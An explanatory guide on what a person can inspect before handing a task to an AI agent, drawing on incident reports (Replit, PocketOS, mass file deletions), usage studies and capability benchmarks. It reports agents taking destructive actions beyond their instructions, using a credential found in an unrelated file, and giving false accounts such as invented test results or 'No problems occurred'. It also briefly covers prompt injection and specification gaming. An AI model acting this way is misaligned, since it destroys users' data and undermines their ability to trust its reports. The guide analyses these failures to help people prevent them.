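# What a careful person should check before handing a task to an AI agent

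## What does handing a task to an AI agent involve, and what can be inspected first?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write answers. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like search files, send email or change database records. Programmers were the first to use agents widely, through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and versions for general office work followed. An agent acts with the access its user gives it, so part of what can go wrong depends on choices people make before it starts. The handover is when a person gives an agent a task and lets it begin. A handover check is anything the person inspects, tests or changes before then.

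People are handing AI agents more work and larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An automated classifier estimated those hours from a small sample of accounts, so the rise is more trustworthy than either percentage. Still, fewer than 1% of the individuals active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of users on company accounts.

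Suppose the manager of a small lettings office, which rents out homes on behalf of landlords, has an agent with access to her mailbox, a shared staff folder and the accounts software. She asks it to find the unpaid invoices and write to the late payers. According to Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), which covers 1.2 million sessions with the company's office agent, the largest category of use was business process and operations, at 33.4%. This category includes jobs like reconciling spreadsheets, which is roughly the first step of her task.

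### How the loop runs

The manager's sentence is a small part of what the model receives. The harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls and applies permissions, adds a good deal of other text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex adds: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask, any standing instructions saved earlier, and the name of the current folder. Her request comes last. The items are also ranked by how much weight the model should give them, and a user's message ranks below instructions from the system or the developer. The model's context is all the text in front of it when it chooses its next action.

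The model uses this context to produce either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the harness reads the tool call, may ask the user for permission, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model, which then produces another message or tool call.

In the lettings office, the first call might search the accounts software for every invoice past its due date. The harness runs the query and appends the list. The next call might search the mailbox for the first name on that list, in case the person has already written to explain. After several more calls, the model generates a call to send a letter, and the harness sends it.

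The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of another tool call. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an agent working from a single prompt stops when it judges that it has finished or needs more information. So unless someone has arranged otherwise, the agent decides when its own work is done. The loop also has no natural pause between reading and acting. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides it into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but says these phases blend together. A user who plans to step in once the agent has finished reading may find that it has already changed something.

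Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a much lower average of around ten actions per prompt in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, though a prompt occasionally set off more than 100.

Everything the agent reads during the task joins the same context as the user's instructions, so the agent may follow a sentence planted in a tenant's email as an instruction (prompt injection). The context also has a maximum size. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the record with a shorter one (compaction), which can drop something the user said at the start.

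The agent also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on an account or system, to connect to the manager's mailbox. Tenants will take any letter it sends from there as coming from her. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents running on a person's own computer usually have that person's privileges, so they can delete any file she can. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can touch, but it may cover less than a user supposes. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and that tools from outside have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox designed this way would not limit what the agent can do in the mailbox.

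### What the user gives away besides the work

If the manager had asked a chatbot to draft a reminder letter, she would have read the draft, fixed the tone, looked up who owed what and sent it herself. A bad draft would have wasted a minute of her time. When she asks the agent, somebody or something still has to settle questions that her one-sentence request doesn't answer: whether a part-payment counts as unpaid, which of a tenant's two addresses to use, how stern to be, and whether a person who is disputing the bill should get a letter at all.

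In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) describe handing a task to an AI agent as giving it the authority to do the task and "considerable discretion over how it is performed". They think this discretion is unavoidable because people delegate in short, loosely specified language. That seems right, at least in the sense that writing a request that settled every detail would take about as long as doing the task.

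In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). The agent took about 16 actions per prompt when it also made most of the planning decisions, compared with eight when the user kept control of execution. So the more a user leaves open, the more the agent tends to do before reporting back. These figures come from one company's coding tool and rely on a model's classifications, and the split may not carry over to office work. The label "execution" may also be misleading there, because in coding it often means choosing a file, while in a lettings office it could mean wording a threat to a tenant.

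The product's name is a poor guide to which kind of request a person is making. Johnston and colleagues found that in a week of June 2026, 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT, the conversational product, used at least one external tool, compared with 60.3% for Codex. Some of that tool use happens in simple conversations. But a person can also hand over a task in what looks like a chat window, so a careful person should check whether the system can take actions.

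### Where the handover check sits among other kinds of oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the authors also work. They found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits and standing instructions before delegating; they drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small ones; they watched it work; and they reviewed the result. Another form is run-time approval, in which the user is prompted to allow or refuse a single action while the agent works.

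People combine these approaches freely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, allowing several answers. About half (50.5%) set constraints in advance, 69.2% interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring. The 69.2% figure seems to conflict with Dhanorkar and colleagues' finding that developers rarely watched their agents at all. Both are probably true, because most people step in sometimes but hardly anyone watches continuously. In usage data from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

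Watching an agent work would have limited value anyway, because it acts so quickly. The median turn in the same data lasted about 45 seconds. If a turn of that length includes several actions, each takes only a few seconds, and an observer finds out about a letter only after the agent has sent it. Correcting an agent mid-run is also unreliable. One developer in Dhanorkar's study had given up on redirecting an agent that went off course, and would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

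Planning with the agent happens early enough to prevent harm, and it probably does more than any other form to get the right job done. But an agreed plan is only text in the agent's context, and nothing forces the agent to follow it. Mittal and colleagues sorted 6,623 accounts of failure that users had posted on Reddit, and 11.5% described an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Forum complaints can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that agreeing on a plan doesn't guarantee the agent will keep to it.

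Reviewing an agent's work afterwards helps a great deal if the user notices the mistake and can undo it, but both conditions fail in the most serious cases. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate kinds of failure, the ones they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are impressions, and only 14 to 17 people judged each kind, but they suggest that review may miss the most severe failures. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents misusing files and found that 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved data that nobody could fully recover. They also point out that once a credential has leaked, the exposure can't be undone.

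Those reports collect things that went wrong, and a sample of ordinary use looks much milder. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. But nearly half of the actions in that sample were software engineering, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The manager's task consists of emailing customers, so she can take almost no reassurance from the low average.

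The main alternative to a handover check is run-time approval, which can stop a single irreversible action just before it happens. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults, whose written answers favoured a similar arrangement in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. But approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Anthropic found that users let Claude Code run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions when they were new to it and in over 40% once they were experienced. More fundamentally, run-time approval depends on standing rules, which are permissions set in advance for a whole class of actions (allow, ask or never). The harness requests approval only for actions that someone has told it to ask about, and people normally settle these rules before the agent starts.

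Some actions are too quick to interrupt or too final to reverse. Removing the agent's ability to take them before handing over the task is the only protection that doesn't rely on a person paying attention at the right second. An agent that was never able to send mail can't send a letter by mistake, however fast it runs and whether or not anybody is watching. The harness or the account itself has to enforce the limit, because the agent may not follow an instruction to hold back.

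Checking at handover is weak because the user knows least at that point. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that what developers do in advance depends on the failures they have seen before or can imagine. Someone new to agents has no past failures to draw on.

### What lies open to inspection, and to whom

Before the agent starts, the user can look at four things:

- The task itself, and how well it matches what the agent does reliably and what she is able to verify (task fit).
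- The agent's reach: everything it can read, change, send or spend with the access it has.
- The material it will read on the way, which for the lettings office means years of email and a folder that any of the staff can add to.
- The brief, her own statement of the task, its limits and what counts as finished.

A person can't inspect beforehand how the model will reason through the job. Even the developers in Dhanorkar's study, who used agents at work every week, said they had little idea what reasoning the agents used or what happened to the data they sent.

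The user is also one of three parties who shape what happens. The company that builds the agent trains or chooses the model, writes the harness and sets the defaults. The defaults matter because many people never change them. One developer in Dhanorkar's interviews used the standard mode and had hardly touched the configuration. The employer who deploys the agent picks the product, decides which accounts to connect and may add safeguards. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed trusted their agents partly because of such safeguards. The user may inherit all of these choices. Another of Dhanorkar's developers had asked a different team to install the agent and believed that team had chosen the model.

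Suppose the owner of the lettings office bought the subscription and set up the three connections, and the manager only types the request. The manager cannot inspect the model, and she did not decide whether the accounts connection can change entries or only read them. But she can check the connection's permissions before she starts, either in the settings or by asking the owner.

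## What has gone wrong in reported cases, and what was visible beforehand?

Most of what outsiders know about damage by AI agents comes from the people affected, who file bug reports or write angry posts that journalists sometimes pick up. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 of these public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, for the first systematic study of coding agents misusing files. Their figures give a fair idea of how such failures happen, but the individual cases are more useful for learning what the user could have seen coming.

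### The 290 reports

Of the 290 reports, 205 were issues on GitHub, where many software makers take bug reports in public. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a national database of security flaws (11). Zhong and colleagues sorted them into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated ways to attack the agent) and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They analysed 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions, had an AI agent label the full set, and then reviewed its output.

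The figures on harm cover only the 207 incidents and exploits. Agents overwrote or emptied files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's personal files, or passwords and keys, so considering only the risk to the project leaves out a large part of the danger. One agent corrupted a settings file while installing an add-on, then deleted the file, along with the user's server configurations and tokens.

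Of the known outcomes, 23% were total losses and 17% were partial losses, so 40% could not be fully repaired. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix, for instance because the user could restore an earlier version from git, the tool programmers use to store successive versions of a project. A user can check for a recent copy before the agent starts, so this is one of the few results in the study that bears directly on handing over a task.

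Agents usually did not acknowledge the harm they had caused. In reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps, in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Users seem to have done much better, as 83% noticed the harm at once in reports that cover whether they noticed. But people who never notice a loss don't report it, so that figure is probably too high. The 8% who stayed unaware are in the data only because security researchers reported the attacks for them.

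Zhong and colleagues also traced the causes in all 290 reports. They found that the model was a cause in 168, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105.

| Where the cause lay | What went wrong | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It generated an action that didn't match the user's intent | 130 |
| Model | It didn't follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| Model | It obeyed planted text (prompt injection) | 21 |
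| Harness | Its safeguards failed to stop the action | 147 |
| Harness | Its fixed permissions were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| User review | The user had switched approvals off | 80 |
| User review | The approval request didn't make clear what the action would do | 31 |

The counts overlap because damage usually takes more than one failure. The model generates a bad action, and then nothing stops it. Among the 130 mismatched actions, 76 involved the wrong goal, as when an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Fifty went beyond what the user asked for. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. In 27, the agent misused the tool. One tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, which is also shorthand for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead.

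Of the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, 38 involved an instruction that the model ignored and 28 involved one that compaction had dropped. Compaction also dropped an instruction in the case of an AI safety researcher whose agent then deleted email from her inbox.

A user could not have seen most of this in advance. In 77 reports, the harness had rules about which files the agent could read or change, but the rules covered only the harness's built-in tools, and the agent could read or change the same files with an ordinary typed command. Anyone who checked the settings would have found a rule that appeared to protect the file. But people who had switched approvals off knew they had done so, and did it to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Leaving approvals on would not have protected all of them, judging by the 31 reports in which the approval request was too obscure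 to be useful.

Zhong and colleagues count the user as a cause only where approvals were the problem, so their figures don't count someone who left a password where the agent could find it, or who had no backup, as a cause. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues give this as an example of a rigid harness, arguing that strict permissions push people to disable them. That may be fair, but the user also chose to turn off the protection and could have reconsidered before the deletion.

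### Replit and PocketOS

The best-known early case dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He wrote on X that he had told the agent to change nothing, and that it then deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and it did.

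Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not contest the story. He called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Before that change, a user in Lemkin's position could have found out that the agent was working on live data and that the freeze existed only as text in its context, but could not have known that the agent would ignore that text or be wrong about the rollback.

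On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent was working in a separate test system at PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token to do that, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a single delete command.

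The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups attached to the volume. The latest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Some of the conditions for this were visible beforehand. PocketOS had stored the token where the agent could read it. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and calls it buried, but a user who checked what could destroy the backups could have found it.

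It is less clear whether the token's reach was visible beforehand. Crane says he created it to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete storage, because nothing warned him when he made it. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, partly agrees. He writes that the token had access to the entire account and that narrower kinds existed, but that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

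*Empty Pockets*, a critical blog post on The Daily WTF, goes through Railway's steps for creating a token and finds that even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment, including deleting storage. So if PocketOS needed to manage domains on its live system, the narrowest token that could do the job could also have deleted the live database. The screen didn't state this danger, but a suspicious user might have inferred it from the lack of any way to limit the token.

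A user who tested deletion by hand in Railway's dashboard could have wrongly concluded that an agent's deletions were reversible too. When a person deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, which left time to undo it. Abdelwahab explains that the same deletion took effect immediately through the programming interface, which scripts and agents use. Railway has since added the delay there too.

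Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, and that Railway's chief executive said his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not customers set up their own. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane did not know this when he wrote his post, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway had not told him whether it could recover anything.

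Crane and his critics also disagree about approvals. Crane complains that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands. The Daily WTF replies that, for outside services such as Railway, the only protection Cursor documents is a prompt to approve each action before it runs, which users can waive. It asserts that PocketOS had waived it. Crane doesn't say in his post how he had set approvals. A waiver for Railway's agent connector may have made no difference, though, because the command he reproduces was an ordinary web request that didn't go through the connector.

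The lettings manager will probably never create a token for managing web domains, but the shared staff folder could easily hold a password that somebody typed into a note years ago. An agent that couldn't open part of the accounts software might find that password and use it, much as Cursor used the token.

### Two cases from the second half of 2026

Newer models can still confuse test data with live data. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov presents the case as a lesson in the risks of unrestricted permissions. Before starting, a developer can check which databases an agent's credentials will open and how complete the backups are. No check would have revealed that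 the agent was going to confuse the two databases, but it could not have destroyed live data if its credentials had opened only the test database.

The other case was in the news by late September. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the deletions to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. If a command to delete everything in a folder follows a junction, it also deletes the contents of the folder the junction leads to.

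Windows can list the junctions inside a folder, so a user could find them before letting an agent delete anything. But many people have never heard of junctions, and other software often creates them in the background. Someone who had checked only that the agent was working in the right folder would have found nothing wrong. How a particular delete command treats junctions is even less widely known, and programmers get it wrong too. A recent copy of the files on a disk that the agent couldn't reach would have limited the loss, even if the user knew nothing about junctions.

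### The deleted season of *The Challenge*

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition that the broadcaster TV4 was due to premiere on 22 November. According to the newspaper's sources, the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the finished edit, and the agent had wiped the project beyond recovery, destroying many hundreds of days of work (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" and postponed the season to the following year, but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

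TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, soon attributed the deletion to the "human factor" and not to an "AI agent that acted independently", according to translated quotes in Landymore (2026), *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. She said the big problem was that the production company's backup had not worked. Landymore points out that her wording does not rule out AI, since a person could have made the mistake while using an AI tool. Five days after the first story, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

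By then the original claim had spread widely. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated it as disputed from the first day. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* led with the claim but included TV4's finding. Tom's Hardware also guessed that the agent's job had been to manage files, because nobody had reported what an agent was doing on the server.

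The claim that this was an agent incident comes from unnamed sources, and the evidence against it comes from an investigation by TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show. Neither account is independent. TV4's finding is more recent and a named executive has backed it, so it seems safer not to count this as an agent incident unless better evidence appears.

Both sides agree that the edit is gone, and Lindqvist's point about the backup holds whoever deleted it. The production company could have found the fault by trying to restore a file from the backup before giving any new person or program access to the server. It still has the raw footage, so it can cut the season again.

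### How far the reports can be trusted

The 290 reports, which span 26 months, show what can go wrong and how, but not how likely a user is to lose data in ordinary use. People don't file bug reports when an agent completes a task without incident. Dividing the number of reports by the number of sessions in Anthropic's study of its office agent would be meaningless, because the reports mostly concern other products and many people who lose a file never report it publicly.

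The mix of causes is uncertain too. Like the Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues sorted, these reports come from people with a reason to write. Someone who opens an issue on GitHub is usually asking a company to fix its product, which may partly explain the high count for the harness. Zhong and colleagues also had some reason to look for faults that software could correct, since they went on to build a file system to contain this kind of damage. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Copilot for only 28, but this doesn't show that Copilot is safer, because nobody has adjusted the counts for how many people use each tool or how readily they complain in public.

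Many reports also give only one side, often within hours of the event, and they aren't always updated when corrections appear. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, records "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery. It also lists the company under real estate, though most of the company's customers rent out cars. Anyone using entries like this one to count permanent losses would wrongly include PocketOS. Leib's news report includes the recovery but describes Cursor as Railway's own product, which would confuse a reader trying to work out whose safeguards failed.

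Cyera, which sells AI security products, advertises 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Given Cyera's commercial interest, the list is better used as leads to follow up than as a measure of how common the problem is. Railway has a similar interest, and its post moves from the deletion to the company's own tools for agents. However, Crane independently confirmed the post's main factual claim, the recovery.

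An agent's own explanation may not show what caused a failure. When Crane asked the agent about the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. He presents this as a confession and describes the agent as "on the record". The Daily WTF objects that a language model answers such a question by producing plausible text from its context. The rules were in the context, so the model could list them whether or not they had anything to do with what went wrong.

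The objection is sound, and the reply supports it. One of the rules the agent quoted forbids destructive git commands, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent confessed to breaking a rule that, as worded, did not cover what it had done. Its statement that it had guessed may be true, but the reply can't establish that. The reply does help to show that the agent deleted the volume despite written warnings against destructive actions in its context, because Crane says the quoted language matches Cursor's instructions and his own project rules.

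A log of the agent's tool calls is much better evidence than the agent's own explanation. In the PocketOS case, the command Railway received identifies the volume and the action, and Railway confirms that it accepted the token as valid. An investigator can work back from there to conditions that existed before the task began, including a file the agent could open that contained a token with access to the whole account.

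## How can a person tell whether a task suits the agent?

A task's fit depends on whether the agent can do that kind of task, whether it does so every time, and whether the user can tell if it has. Benchmarks and product launches mostly cover the first, so the other two are easy to forget. Limiting what an agent can access doesn't improve its work, so an agent that can only write drafts can still write bad ones.

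### Can the agent do this kind of task?

The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its software tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the curve predicts an 80% chance. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks the agent can manage, which it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

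An agent's time horizon depends heavily on whether it is measured at 50% or 80% success. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), gives METR's results for GPT-5 in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR fits a logistic curve, meaning that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Extending the curve through those two points gives a 95% horizon of under four minutes, so the two-hour figure offers little reassurance to anyone who needs a job done right nineteen times in twenty. The 95% figure is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

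Horizons are much longer now. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and in May 2026 METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% figure, as METR's headline numbers usually are, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as wide as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about seven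 hours.

The growth rate of agents' time horizons is better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, horizons roughly triple in six months, so a task that an agent failed in June may be worth trying again in December.

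Task length is also a poor guide to whether an agent can do a small job. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the time horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take a person about two minutes and tasks that take about 30. Many office jobs fall in that range. If the pattern holds outside software, knowing that a letter takes eight minutes to write barely helps predict whether an agent will get it right.

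Results from real work are lower and much more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. A user who knew only the 79% figure would badly misjudge how the agents do on the other two kinds of task.

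In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. His ratios imply that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with 26.7 hours on the benchmark trend. The 26.7 hours is his projection from other test scores, not a METR measurement, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful. Some of the workplace tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. Even so, going by the OpenAI figures, an agent that completes nearly half of the jobs lasting two to four hours may reach 80% success only on jobs of around 12 minutes.

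OSWorld 2.0, which is closer to office work, tests whether an agent can operate a computer. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, OpenAI invites users to delegate "with greater confidence" and reports a score of 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but the score is still more than a quarter short of full marks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's overall capability index.

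Poor judgement probably explains part of the shortfall. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models are improving here too. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below" it.

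The agent with the highest overall ranking can also be the wrong choice for a particular task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). Someone choosing an agent for coding would do slightly better with Claude Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

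A person can't tell from these averages whether an agent can do a particular job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR says its human times are like those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The lettings manager's task depends on things she knows and the agent doesn't, for example that one tenant always pays late but never misses a payment.

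### Does it succeed every time?

One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it will do it reliably. If an agent succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts, but only a 2% chance of succeeding in all six. A product demonstration, or a colleague's story about an agent that sorted out her whole inbox, requires only one success.

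Small failure rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result, its chance of completing 50 steps is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%. To have a 90% chance, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. Likewise, an agent that completes each task with 90% reliability has about a 43% chance of completing eight tasks in a row.

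Error recovery improves these odds considerably. An agent that misspells a file name usually gets an error message and tries again. If it catches and repairs half of its errors, the effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 78%. If it repairs four in five, the chance is about 90%. The multiplication that sceptics of agents often rely on is therefore too pessimistic for work where mistakes trigger error messages, and more accurate for work where they don't. For example, an agent that sends a letter to a tenant who has already paid will rarely get an error message, and it can't take the letter back.

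The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and often they aren't. If the agent misunderstands how the accounts software records part-payments, it will probably get all of them wrong. If eight tasks share a single 10% risk, there is a 90% chance that all eight succeed, compared with 43% if the risks were independent, and a 10% chance that all eight fail.

METR's data on GPT-5 show that success can depend strongly on the particular task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So a trial run is better evidence about a given task than a published average. If the agent has even odds on the inconsistent tasks, then out of twelve tasks it will succeed at the first attempt on the four it always completes and on about two of the four inconsistent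 ones. It will succeed again on about five of those six. One successful trial therefore raises the expected success rate on that task from 50% to about 83%.

Showing that an agent is reliable takes many more trials, though. Suppose the manager tries the agent on 20 past cases and it gets all of them right. An agent that fails 14% of the time would still do this about one time in twenty, so at 95% confidence she can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 14%. (The limit is 1 minus the twentieth root of 0.05.) At the same confidence, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 successes with no failures, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299.

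Even those limits hold only if the trials are independent and representative. Twenty letters from one run share the same brief and misunderstandings, so they are closer to one trial than to 20. Testing the agent on 20 tenants who each owe one month's rent doesn't show how it would handle a tenant who is withholding rent over a broken boiler. A trial also tests a particular model with particular tools, so the evidence weakens when the supplier replaces the model.

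### Can the user tell whether it has succeeded?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, gives the most developed rule for deciding whether a task is suitable, called "contract-first decomposition". Under this rule, a person delegates a task only if someone or something can verify the outcome precisely. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the person divides the task into smaller ones until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test.

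They describe a task by eleven characteristics:

- complexity, the difficulty of the task and its number of steps
- criticality, or how bad a failure would be
- uncertainty about the inputs, the surroundings or the chance of success
- duration
- cost
- resource requirements, including tools and access to data
- constraints, whether practical, legal or ethical
- verifiability, the ease and cost of checking the result
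- reversibility
- contextuality, or how much background the task needs and how sensitive it is
- subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of taste

The list is useful mainly because it separates how hard a task is to do from how hard it is to check. A mathematical proof may take months to find but only seconds for a proof-checking program to confirm. Almost anyone could search a mailbox for complaints about a bill, but if the search finds none, someone has to repeat it to confirm that.

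Contract-first decomposition goes too far as a strict rule. Nobody needs to verify a list of suggested names for a newsletter, because a bad list does no harm. People also delegate much that they can't check, such as legal work, on the strength of a professional's record. Tomašev and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they allow tasks that are hard to verify to go to highly trusted agents or come with expensive oversight. That is more sensible than the strict rule, but it leaves open how a user could come to trust an agent that much.

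Dividing the task can also hide an error that is visible only in the whole. The manager could find every letter the agent drafts correct and still not notice that it missed four tenants. An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the work properly. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this as specification gaming, and METR has people review suspicious runs for it before publishing a result. A check is weaker if the agent can see and influence it, as with a total the agent calculates itself.

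They propose a framework for markets in which agents bid for work under automated contracts. The manager has no such market, but their point that delegation has overhead still applies to her. They describe a "complexity floor" below which the overhead of negotiating and verifying exceeds the value of the task, so it makes more sense to do a small, routine task directly.

### What checking does to the sums

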